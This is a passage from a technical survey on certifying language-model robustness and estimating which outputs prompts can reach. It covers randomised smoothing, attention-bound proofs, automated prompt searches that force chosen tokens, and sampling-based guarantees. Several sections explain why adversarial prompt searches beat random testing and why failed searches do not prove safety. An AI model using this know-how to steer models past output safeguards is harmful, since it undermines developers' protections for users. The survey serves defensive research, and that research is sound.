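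For larger models, a common method is randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. Suppose the method hides each token in a copy independently with probability 0.9. If an attacker replaces three tokens, the copies that hide all three are unchanged. These make up $0.9^3$, or 72.9 per cent, of all copies, so the attack can change at most 27.1 per cent of the votes. An answer that had more than 77.1 per cent of the votes before the attack keeps its majority.

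This argument fails against seven changed tokens, even for a unanimous vote, because the attack can affect 52 per cent of the copies. Hiding more tokens would extend the guarantee but leave the model less text to work with. The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the original model, and it is statistical because a program can only estimate the shares from a sample.

*CluCERT* (2025) uses synonym-based smoothing to certify the predictions of large language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 method that deletes tokens at random and can give guarantees against very long suffixes added to a prompt. The share of prompts it can certify depends closely on its detector's accuracy on the original text. A guarantee about a detector does not establish which outputs the language model itself can produce.

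Image classifiers with attention allow stricter proofs, but only for small models. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improves one step of the linear relaxation methods described for neural controllers. In this step, a verifier has an interval for each attention score and computes the smallest possible attention-weighted average of a set of values. The minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its interval. With $K$ scores there are $2^K$ combinations of ends, but in the best one, the scores for the smallest values are at their upper ends and the rest are at their lower ends, which leaves only $K + 1$ candidates.

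One test used a classifier that divides each image into 16 patches and distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, this method raised the share of certified images from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1 to only 1.2 per cent. These percentages count only images that the classifier gets right without any change.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can do better if it knows only the intervals of the scores. Intervals don't capture how the scores vary together. For example, if two values are 0 and 1 and both scores lie in $[0, 1]$, the best bounds that intervals can give on the softmax-weighted average are 0.27 and 0.73, but if the two scores are always equal, the average is always 0.5.

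*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) includes some of this missing information for one attention head at a time. Attention scores are products of queries and keys. Finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens when both queries and keys can vary within boxes, but it takes polynomial time when the query is fixed. For the harder case, Ataei gives a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the permitted change. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this bound was tighter than the one from linear relaxation, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

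These tests allow small continuous changes to the vectors that a head reads. Such a region may contain no other token's vector, in which case the certificate covers no other prompt. The table compares the methods:

| Work | Model | Changes covered | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S-GBT* | Text classifiers | Replacement of words by near neighbours | Proof that the label stays the same |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | BERT-tiny to GPT-2 scale | Sets of activations, for example around paraphrases | Outer approximation |
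| *CluCERT* | Large language models used for prediction | Replacement of words by synonyms | Statistical, for a majority vote |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Small image classifiers | Limited change to every pixel | Proof that the label stays the same |
| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | Small changes to the vectors a head reads | Bound on one head's output |

None of these methods covers every ten-token prompt to a complete language model. But an exact calculation over all such prompts is feasible for a single attention head in the first layer. Ataei proves that the worst case over a list of token substitutions can be computed efficiently for one head, and the list can be the whole vocabulary.

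To see why, fix the token at the last position, which determines the query. If position $j$ holds token $v$, let $w_j(v)$ be its weight and $r_j(v)$ the quantity we want to bound, such as its value's contribution to a particular output score. The head's output is then the average

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j(v_j)\, r_j(v_j)}{\sum_j w_j(v_j)}.$$

This average exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when $\sum_j w_j(v_j)\,(r_j(v_j) - \lambda)$ is positive. Each term involves only one position, so an algorithm can choose the best token for each position separately, then adjust $\lambda$ until the largest possible sum is zero. That value of $\lambda$ is the exact maximum of the average. Although there are $10^{45}$ prompts, repeating this for every last token requires about nine billion weights, which a modern computer can calculate quickly.

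The calculation works because each vector in the first layer depends on only one token. After one layer of attention, the vector at the tenth position depends on all ten tokens, so the algorithm can no longer choose them separately.

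## The output of a language model over all short prompts

A language model's hidden states are too numerous to list and too scattered for a convex set to describe well, but an ordinary user sees only the next token, which comes from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The set of next tokens that some prompt can produce therefore fits in a short table, with a yes or no for each token. Filling in the table can still be very hard, because a "no" is correct only if no admissible prompt produces that token.

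### The definition

Take a fixed text $x_0$ and put a prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens in front of it. Under greedy decoding, the model continues the combined string with its most likely token, $G(u + x_0)$. The reachable output set is

$$R_y^k(x_0) = \{\, G(u + x_0) : |u| \le k \,\}.$$

Bhargava and colleagues define the reachable set for outputs of any length but test it only for single tokens. They treat the order of the prompt and the fixed text as a design choice and put the prompt first, which suits a developer whose instructions come before the fixed text. The order would be reversed for a chatbot user, who types after the developer's instructions.

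The definition excludes the trivial case in which the user types the output, so the model must generate it immediately after $x_0$. The prompt may still contain the target. If the user prompts the model to say "banana" and it does, that counts as a success.

A model is output controllable in the strict sense if every output is reachable from every text. Since nobody can check all texts and outputs, Bhargava and colleagues propose a statistical version. Given a dataset of pairs $(x_0, y)$, a model is $k$-$\varepsilon$ controllable if

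$$\Pr\{\, y \notin R_y^k(x_0) \,\} \le \varepsilon$$

for a pair drawn from the dataset. If prompts of up to ten tokens can produce the target in 97 per cent of the pairs, for example, the model is $k$-$\varepsilon$ controllable with $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The value of $\varepsilon$ describes the model and the dataset together, so the same model can have a small $\varepsilon$ for likely targets and a large one for unlikely targets.

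### Searches on models from 2023

Bhargava and colleagues took short texts from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and ran an automated search over tokens for prompts that produce a chosen next token. They tested three open-weight models, which are small and old by current standards. In the main test, the texts were 8 to 32 tokens long and the target was the token that came next in the article. In the other tests, the target was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens, or a token drawn uniformly from the model's whole ranking of tokens.

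| Target | Model | Pairs | Reached with at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.16% |
| Actual next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.64% |
| Actual next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.00% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.39% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.49% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.71% |
| Drawn uniformly by rank | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.43% |

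The samples are too small to support fine comparisons. The figure for 616 pairs has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the 1,875 pairs come from only 25 texts. Comparing model families is also difficult because they divide text into different tokens. Bhargava and colleagues give a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens for Llama and 65,536 for Falcon, so there are more possible ten-token prompts for Falcon than for Llama.

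The uniform test has the lowest success rate, but it may matter most for security. Some of the tokens Falcon-7b ranked as least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets the search reached, prompt length hardly depended on the token's original rank. A very low probability on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that a token is unreachable.

In the tests with more likely targets, each extra prompt token reduced the share of unreached targets by a roughly constant factor. Extrapolating this trend to longer prompts would be risky, because if some targets can't be reached by a prompt of any length, the share of unreached targets can't fall below the share of those targets.

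Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the next-token test on current models. The 2026 survey *When control meets large language models* still presents the 2023 definitions. Cheng and colleagues studied newer language models and image generators in dialogue and concluded that they are seldom controllable even on simple tasks. This does not directly contradict the next-token result, because they measured properties of whole replies, used random inputs instead of optimised ones, and counted a target only if the model could reach it from every starting point.

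### What a failed search shows

A successful prompt proves that the target is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove it unreachable. For ten-token prompts, the search tried about 26,000 candidates per target, out of the roughly $10^{48}$ that Falcon's vocabulary allows.

The percentages in the table are therefore lower bounds. In the uniform test, the search reached 286 of the 616 targets. The other 330 (53.57 per cent) may or may not be reachable, so the smallest $\varepsilon$ for the 616 pairs could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5357. Bhargava and colleagues say their experiments give only a lower bound on the reachable set, but they also describe more than half of the targets as unreachable, which the experiment can't show.

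A lower bound is useful to a developer who wants to steer a model, because each successful search finds a prompt that works. Someone who wants to rule out an output needs an upper bound, which these experiments don't provide. A weaker search would make the model look safer. If a developer changes a model so that this search fails more often, the reachable set may not have shrunk.

A complete search is possible for very short prompts. Based on Bhargava and colleagues' timings, running Falcon-7b on all 65,536 one-token prompts takes one to four minutes on a single data-centre processor. Recording the most likely next token for each prompt gives the exact reachable set for the given text. On the same processor, all 4.3 billion two-token prompts would take between 45 and 182 days, and three-token prompts would take thousands of years.

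### Proving that a token is out of reach

Some upper bounds cover all prompts, but they exclude very little. The self-attention theorem from the previous section applies to one attention operation, not to a full model. Another bound uses only the model's last layer, which gives token $i$ the score $w_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden vector and $w_i$ is a vector of learned weights. If $w_i$ is a weighted average of other tokens' weight vectors, token $i$'s score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them, whatever $h$ is.

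In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the scores of A and B were $x_1$ and $x_2$. If C's score were $0.5(x_1 + x_2)$, C could tie with A and B but never beat both. A linear program can check each token in a vocabulary for this property. If a token's weight vector is not a weighted average of other tokens' weight vectors, some vector $h$ gives that token the highest score, though there may be no prompt that leads to that $h$.

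Such tokens can occur because the hidden vector has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 public language and translation models and found such tokens in 13, though even there they were very rare. The same check on Falcon-7b could probably settle only a few of the 330 open cases.

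If a token fails this check, no prompt of any length can reach it. The check is an outer approximation that replaces the set of reachable hidden vectors with the entire space. This makes the check easy, but it is also why almost every token passes.

Even a proof that one token is unreachable wouldn't show that a model can't be made to output a given word or idea, because it could spell the word with other tokens or phrase the idea differently. A proof of that broader claim would have to cover every phrasing, every text that might surround the prompt, and prompts far longer than ten tokens.

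Failed attacks are still useful evidence of how hard an attack is. If experts search for months without success, an attacker with less time and skill will probably fail too. Jiang and Haghtalab make a related point about their surjectivity theorem, which guarantees that an input exists but not that anyone can find it with a feasible amount of computation. A developer may reasonably rely on that difficulty as long as they don't present it as proof that an attack is impossible, since better search methods can remove the difficulty without any change to the model.

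### Probability thresholds and meaningful sentences

When a model samples its tokens instead of using greedy decoding, every token has a nonzero probability at each step. Every string of tokens is then possible after every prompt, so defining reachable outputs as all possible outputs would make every string reachable.

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, deal with this by requiring a minimum probability $\theta$:

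$$R_\theta = \{\, x : P(x) \ge \theta \,\}.$$

Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, a prompt can have at most $1/\theta$ outputs in this set. If $\theta$ is above one half, each prompt has at most one, much as with greedy decoding. Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce that sentence in a limited number of steps with probability close to 1.

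They count a sentence as meaningful if someone could have assembled it from pieces of text found on the internet, even if it isn't true or sensible. They introduce this restriction because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are $10^{4000}$ possible strings. A model trained on human text gives most of the gibberish a probability close to zero, so hardly any model would be controllable if it had to be able to produce those strings too.

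Soatto and colleagues also group sentences by meaning, counting two sentences as having the same meaning if a classifier trained on human judgements puts them in the same class. For security, a meaning is a better unit than an exact string. If a model generates each token of a particular 200-token answer with probability 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is only about 0.000035, but the model may still be almost certain to give the same information in some wording.

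They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings, so a skilled adversary could steer it anywhere. They add that the designer can steer it too, by adding inputs that turn the conversation away from a toxic region before it gets there. Computing the best such inputs means solving a contest between designer and adversary, which they don't expect to be tractable for today's models without further assumptions.

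The conclusion depends heavily on a postulate. Soatto and colleagues give a sufficient condition for controlling the last few tokens, which requires that, with the rest of the context fixed, changing the token at one particular position produces each possible model output exactly once. This is clearly false for greedy next tokens, since changing one early word in a long text often leaves the next token the same. They instead postulate that the map from input meanings to output meanings is effectively one-to-one and covers every meaning, and they treat prompt engineering as the way to invert it.

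That is close to assuming what they want to prove. They call the postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that it cannot yet be tested. Their experiments test whether language models can judge sentences as human annotators do, not whether prompts can reach particular meanings.

Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction to meaningful sentences leaves out unusual inputs and outputs and so makes the results hard to use in practice. Soatto and colleagues concede part of this. They say that a model fed gibberish operates outside its training distribution, where its reachable set can't be predicted.

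The objection is strong for inputs. An attacker can type anything, and an automated search may return a string that no person would write. If we consider only meaningful prompts, we get an inner approximation of the reachable set. Any output we find is still reachable, but a proof that no meaningful prompt produces an output wouldn't show that no other prompt does. The restriction would be justified only if a filter rejected all other prompts before they reached the model. Such a filter would need a precise rule, and Soatto and colleagues don't specify how long the pieces of internet text must be. If a piece could be a single token, every string would be meaningful.

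The case for restricting the outputs is stronger. A developer wants to know whether a model will give dangerous instructions rather than whether it can produce a particular string of unrelated word fragments. The uniform test on Falcon-7b draws its targets from the entire vocabulary, so its 46.43 per cent may be a poor guide to outputs that anyone would want to prevent.

### Longer outputs

Bhargava and colleagues leave outputs of several tokens to future work, but counting proves that most strings longer than the prompt are unreachable. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one continuation, so ten-token prompts to Falcon can produce at most about $10^{48}$ different outputs, however long the outputs are. There are about $10^{96}$ strings of 20 tokens, so at most one in $10^{48}$ of them is reachable from a given text. A model therefore can't be output controllable in the strict sense if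 its prompts must be shorter than its outputs.

This count doesn't show which strings are unreachable, and they may all be strings that nobody would want to read. If each token of a sensible 20-token sentence had about 30 reasonable successors, there would be about $10^{29}$ such sentences, far fewer than the available prompts. Nearly all the unreachable strings are gibberish, which is another reason for the restriction on outputs.

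Longer generation also changes the dynamics. After the prompt, the model appends one token at a time to its own input, with nothing further from the user. Like the narrow ReLU networks that run repeatedly on their own output, a transformer used this way can simulate a Turing machine.

### Prompts as programs

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer, with a vocabulary of 23 tokens, that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple two-tape machine and consists of instructions such as "move left on tape A", "write 1 on tape B" or "if this cell contains 1, jump back three instructions". One example program checks whether a string of brackets is balanced.

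The transformer runs the program by writing a log. At each step it generates one or more tokens that record which instruction it has just carried out and whether it jumped. This log is its only record of the tapes. It can reconstruct the machine's state by attending to the log, for instance by comparing the numbers of left and right moves to find the head's position. When the program halts, the transformer writes a marker, the answer and a stop token.

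Qiu and colleagues cite a result that a transformer can't determine whether an input of arbitrary length contains an odd or even number of 1s unless it generates a log of its steps. With the log, it can carry out $t$ steps of an ordinary Turing machine by generating on the order of $t \log t$ tokens.

They present this as a foundation for prompt engineering, but it also implies that reachability over an unbounded horizon is undecidable for this transformer, even if the user adds no prompt. If the fixed text is a program and the target is the marker that precedes the answer, the transformer eventually generates the marker exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every program.

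Limiting the number of generated tokens makes the problem decidable, but it can still be hard. For example, the fixed text can be a program that checks whether a truth assignment satisfies a logical formula, and the admissible prompts can be only those that correctly encode an assignment. Some admissible prompt then leads to the answer "yes" exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary. Malformed prompts are excluded because one of them might produce a "yes" in some unintended way, like the invalid tapes in the section on ReLU networks.

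The undecidability conclusion depends on several idealisations. The most important is an unlimited context, which is needed because the log grows with every step and the transformer may have to look back at any part of it. A real model reads at most some number $C$ of tokens. If it drops the oldest token whenever the context is full, it has finitely many states, so a greedy run must either stop or repeat a state and then loop forever. An algorithm could in principle detect the loop, although with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and $C = 1{,}000$ there are about $10^{4816}$ states.

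The construction also needs numbers whose precision grows with the length of the run. The basic theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but Qiu and colleagues show that it is enough for the number of bits to be proportional to the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time. In a text of $I$ tokens, attention may have to distinguish values that differ by on the order of $1/I^5$. Ignoring constant factors, that is $10^{-20}$ for 10,000 tokens, which is too fine for 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1. At any fixed precision, this construction fails once the text is long enough.

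Their transformer also uses hardmax attention, which attends only to the positions with the highest score. Softmax attention gives every position some weight, so in a long log the many irrelevant positions could together outweigh the one that matters. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide reachability for every idealised transformer. Because the transformer's parameters are specially chosen, it doesn't show that any trained model can run arbitrary programs this reliably.

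In practice, a service that runs a language model also limits the length of each reply. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, computing the model's reply to one prompt under greedy decoding takes at most 1,000 generation steps, so the obstacle is the number of prompts to check.

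## A dialogue with a generative model, estimated by sampling

No one can run a language model on every prompt, and the proofs that cover all prompts exclude very little. An approach that takes less computation is to run the model on random inputs, record one simple property of each reply, and calculate what the results imply about untested inputs. Cheng and colleagues have developed this approach for conversations with language models and image generators.

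The method treats the model as a black box and needs no access to its weights or activations. Each turn of the conversation is one time step. The conversation begins from an initial state, such as an opening remark. The user sends a request, the model replies, and the user can respond. A program then measures some property of the latest reply, such as its length, its formality on a scale from 0 to 1, or the number of cars in a picture. Every run starts from the beginning, so the method doesn't need the recursion from the first section, which would have to run on whole transcripts.

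### Bins and a probability threshold

Prompts are countable, so a deterministic model can produce only countably many formality scores and may never produce a particular score exactly. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the range of a continuous measurement into $N$ bins of width $\gamma$ and look for the bins that the model can reach. If a measurement has only a few values, such as "even" or "odd", each value is its own bin.

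The method also needs a probability distribution over inputs and a threshold $p$, and its guarantee ignores every bin that a random run hits with a probability below $p$. For a bin above the threshold, the chance that $m$ independent runs all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

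$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

Cheng and colleagues also require $m \ge N$. With 20 bins, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 597 runs. Doubling the number of bins adds only 69 runs, but reducing $p$ to 0.001 instead raises the total to 5,989. The formula doesn't include the size of the model or the number of turns.

For a continuous measurement, the estimated set consists of all values within $\gamma$ of an observed one, so it can include values that no input produces.

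Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. They used 10,000 scored replies as a stand-in for the true distribution and repeated the estimate 200 times. The formula required 104 runs, but about 40 were enough. Some excess is expected because the formula's bound has to hold for every possible distribution.

### Many starting points

To estimate controllability, Cheng and colleagues look for the $\alpha$-controllable set, which consists of the bins that can be reached with probability at least $p$ from at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of initial states. They draw $k$ initial states at random, estimate the reachable set from each one and keep only the bins that appear in all $k$ sets.

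Suppose that too few initial states reach a certain bin. The chance that $k$ random initial states all reach it is then less than $(1-\alpha)^k$. Cheng and colleagues make this small by requiring

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the total weight of the wrongly included bins, where a bin's weight is the share of initial states that reach it. The chance of exceeding this limit is at most $\delta_C$, provided that all $k$ reachable sets are accurate. If each of them fails with probability at most $\delta_R$, the overall confidence is at least

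$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, the formula gives 57 initial states. Allowing an error of $\delta_R = 0.05$ for each state would reduce the overall confidence to 5 per cent, because $0.95^{57}$ is about 0.054. With $\delta_R = 0.0005$, the overall confidence is about 92 per cent. For 20 bins and $p = 0.01$, this takes 1,055 runs per initial state, or about 60,000 conversations in all. Cheng and colleagues' software searches for the values of $\delta_C$ and $\delta_R$ that need the fewest runs. For their formality experiments, which have ten bins, $p = 0.05$ and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, the minimum works out at about 12,400 conversations.

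The proof seems to have a gap, because runs can also hit bins just below the threshold. Suppose a bin has probability 0.011 from 80 per cent of initial states and 0.009 from the rest. It doesn't belong to the $\alpha$-controllable set, but 1,055 runs will almost certainly hit it from every initial state, so it stays in the estimate. Its weight is 0.8, far above the limit of 0.05. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the output is possible, since the model can produce it from every initial state.

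The opposite error matters more for interpreting the experiments. When $\alpha$ is greater than zero, the estimate can lose a bin that belongs to the $\alpha$-controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues say it never does. For $\alpha = 0.1$, a bin that 92 per cent of initial states can reach belongs to the set, but the chance that 57 random initial states can all reach it is below 1 per cent. Even a bin that 99 per cent can reach is lost 44 per cent of the time. The method can therefore make a model look less controllable than it is.

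### Coverage and calibration

The experiments measure coverage and calibration. Coverage is the share of the desired range that lies in the estimated controllable set. Calibration is how closely the result follows the request, which Cheng and colleagues measure with correlations and the mean absolute error. A radio with random numbers printed around its volume knob has full coverage but no calibration, because the knob can reach every volume but the numbers don't correspond to the volumes.

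In the main experiment, a program draws a target formality uniformly between 0 and 1 and asks a language model for a story with that formality. A separate neural network scores the story. If the score misses the target, the program gives the model both numbers, says whether the story was too formal or too informal, and asks again, for up to five turns. The initial states are opening remarks written by another language model.

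Without examples, none of the three models tested (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) covered the full range within five turns, and all three tended to produce text that was too formal. When the first request included five example texts with their formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, the examples helped more than the feedback, since one turn with examples gave wider coverage than five turns without them. The feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more than the examples did.

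Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09. In its transcripts, it usually picked the example closest to the request and changed a few words. When asked for 25.65 per cent formality, it first scored 12.27 and then, after feedback, 25.24. When asked for 96.31 per cent, it scored between 99.62 and 99.72 on its first four attempts, three of which were versions of "Kindly proceed to the designated location".

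Success on one task was a poor guide to success on another. The table shows the coverage after five turns with five examples:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Partial | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| Even or odd number | Partial | 100% | Partial |

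SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it failed from enough initial states that it did not count as controllable. In the word-length task, Qwen3-4B often used stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog."

Among versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, larger models covered more of the formality range. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. Even the largest version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for answers chosen at random. Cheng and colleagues tested no larger language model, so the results are weak evidence about the leading commercial ones.

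They also asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, although its counts correlated strongly with the numbers requested. This test used a single initial state, so it measured reachability from that state rather than controllability across many initial states.

When Cheng and colleagues asked for an object in a corner or in the centre, the models mostly put it in the centre. In the main text, they call control over position poor and say that colour saturation is not controllable. But they report in the appendix that FLUX-s reached all five positions, and that FLUX-s and SDXL reached the full range of saturation. The correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so these two models had full coverage of saturation but almost no calibration. Cheng and colleagues' definition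 of controllability requires only coverage, so the description in the appendix is more accurate than the one in the main text.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the chosen distribution of inputs, as Cheng and colleagues warn. In the formality experiment, the program chooses only the requested formality, once per conversation, and a template supplies everything else. A gap in the coverage therefore shows a weakness of this way of asking, not that no prompt would work. Cheng and colleagues say they checked by hand that the requested values are reachable with some input.

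The threshold can exclude outputs even if the model obeys every request. The word-length task has 80 bins, so a model that obeyed every request would land in each bin with probability 0.0125. The experiments use a threshold of $p = 0.05$, so the guarantee would cover none of them. It would also cover none of the 21 numbers in the counting task, because a perfect image generator would produce each with probability 0.048. The low coverage in the word-length task may still reflect real failures, but the stated confidence level doesn't apply to it. The guarantee can cover all $N$ bins only if the threshold is at most $1/N$.

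Cheng and colleagues suggest using the method to test hypotheses. In their example, a developer wants to know whether prompts can produce every toxicity score from 0 to 0.4, with eight bins and $p = 0.001$. They ask for 2,204 runs, but their formula requires 5,073 and guarantees only about 12 per cent confidence with 2,204. They conclude that the range is not reachable if some bins stay empty. Even with enough runs, that result would show only that at least one bin has a probability below 0.001 under the chosen prompts.

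This can still be valuable to a developer worried about ordinary use. If 2,995 random conversations contain no dangerous reply, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations of this kind would contain one. But if a service handles a million such conversations a day, hundreds of them might still contain a dangerous reply.

An attacker can choose prompts that the test distribution almost never generates. Suppose the test draws ten tokens uniformly from Falcon's vocabulary, and exactly one of the $10^{48}$ possible prompts leads to a dangerous reply. Random sampling would need around $10^{48}$ runs to have a good chance of finding it, whereas a targeted search, like the one in the previous section, can use the results of earlier attempts. A developer could also draw the test prompts from an automated attack program. The guarantee would then bound that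 program's success rate, but a better program would require a new test.

### Boxes around samples

Cheng and colleagues based their method on Devonport and Arcak (2019), in *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification*, who estimate the reachable set of a system with $n$ state variables. One of their methods runs the system from random initial states with random inputs and draws the smallest upright box around the end points. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the box contains a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability if the number of runs is at least

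$$\frac{2n}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

The proof uses the outermost slice of the distribution on each of the $2n$ sides, just thick enough to hold a probability of $\varepsilon/2n$. If at least one run lands in every slice, the box misses a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The rest of the proof is the same as for Cheng and colleagues' bins. Devonport and Arcak's other method trains a classifier to trace the set's boundary. It can be more accurate than a box, but the proven guarantee applies only to the box.

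Cheng and colleagues use bins instead of a box because a box also includes any gaps between the reachable values. If a model produces toxicity scores only below 0.07 and between 0.5 and 0.8, the box is the whole interval from 0 to 0.8.

These guarantees are called probably approximately correct, or PAC. In the general form that *pacSTL* (2025) uses, the estimate contains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability, with confidence at least $1-\beta$ over the random samples. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) prove that several popular ways of obtaining such guarantees are formally related, though their interpretations differ subtly. The simplest is the holdout method, which tests a finished estimate on fresh runs. If 299 fresh runs all end inside the estimate, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses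 less than 1 per cent of the probability. The number of runs needed does not depend on the dimension.

But an estimate that leaves out little probability can still leave out a large region. In the halving system from the first section, about one random run in 48,000 ends above 1.7 after three steps, and about as many end below −1.7. By Devonport and Arcak's formula, 738 runs are enough for an interval that contains 99 per cent of the probability with 95 per cent confidence, but there is a 97 per cent chance that none of them ends in either region. Getting at least one run in each region with 95 per cent confidence takes about 177,000 runs.

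### Recovering the shape of the set

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask how many samples are needed to recover the reachable set's actual shape. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. If this error is small, every point of the reachable set is close to the estimate, even in regions that are very improbable.

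They study continuous-time systems without inputs, so only the initial state is random. Their assumptions exclude the features that are hardest to capture by sampling. The initial set can't have thin spikes, because each point must lie in a ball of fixed radius $r_0$ that fits inside the set. The sampling density must stay above a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the uniform density. The dynamics must be Lipschitz with constant $L$, so the distance between two trajectories can grow by at most a factor of $e^{LT}$ over a time $T$.

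Let $R$ be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, and $r$ the permitted error. Liu and colleagues prove that for small enough $r$, any method that uses fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2^{n+1}}\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{r}\right)^{n}\log\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

independent samples fails with probability greater than $\delta$ on at least one system that satisfies the assumptions.

The proof compares two initial sets, each the same ball with one small hole in a different place. The dynamics enlarge everything by a factor of $e^{LT}$, so a hole with a radius slightly above $2e^{-LT}r$ grows to a radius slightly above $2r$. No estimate can then be within $r$ of both final sets. They can be told apart only if a sample lands where one of the sets has its hole, and the probability of this is about $(2e^{-LT}r/R)^n$.

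They also prove an upper bound for how well the samples cover the set. In the appendix it is roughly $4^n/\rho$ times $(e^{LT}R/r)^n$, times logarithmic factors. The main text gives a weaker version with $e^{3LT}$. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) brings the upper and lower bounds within a factor of $2 \cdot 4^n$ of each other, up to logarithmic factors, and proves that contracting dynamics need fewer samples.

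The table compares the number of runs that is enough for Devonport and Arcak's box with the minimum for the shape in the worst case. The confidence is 95 per cent, the box contains 99 per cent of the probability, and $e^{LT}R$ is 12 times $r$:

| State variables | Enough for the box | Minimum for the shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,753 | 42 |
| 4 | 4,061 | 1,493 |
| 8 | 9,230 | 1.9 million |
| 20 | 26,739 | $4.2 \times 10^{15}$ |
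| 4,096 | 9.8 million | about $10^{3187}$ |

The theorem requires the ratio $e^{LT}R/r$ to be above 8, and even a ratio of 2 would give about $10^{1233}$ when raised to the 4,096th power.

Cheng and colleagues' modest sample sizes are consistent with these numbers. In both cases the number of runs needed is roughly one divided by the smallest probability that matters, times a logarithm. Cheng and colleagues choose this probability and ignore everything below it. For Liu and colleagues, every ball of radius $r$ around a reachable state matters, and the probability of such a ball shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Bins have the same problem when the measurement has many dimensions. Dividing each of 4,096 activations into two bins would give $2^{4096}$ bins, again about $10^{1233}$. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by measuring one property at a time, and for difficult cases they recommend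 only two bins, safe and unsafe.

The lower bound also doesn't apply directly to a language model, because a conversation has inputs at every turn and its reachable states are isolated points instead of a region with volume. Running the model on each of the roughly $10^{45}$ ten-token prompts would recover the set exactly, with far fewer than $10^{1233}$ runs. Even among the systems that Liu and colleagues study, a particular one may need far fewer samples than the worst case.

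### Random and adversarial sampling

The problem is easier in one respect without inputs, because inputs can concentrate the end points in a small part of the reachable set, as they do in the halving system. Liu and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover such cases, in which important regions may have very little probability.

One of their experiments shows how much the sampling distribution can affect the error of the estimate. They sampled initial states from a disc in three ways, ran the same linear system from them and estimated the final reachable set from a million end points. Uniform sampling gave an error of about 0.007. The error for the same reachable set was 0.18 when the sampling density fell to zero towards the edge of the disc, in proportion to the fourth power of the distance from the edge.

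They also tested a method that looks for unusual end points. It uses gradients to move each initial state so that its end point lands further from the centre of those found so far, and adds the new end points to the collection. They compared this with uniform sampling on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. From the slopes they report, we can calculate how many times more samples it takes to halve the error:

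| State variables | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

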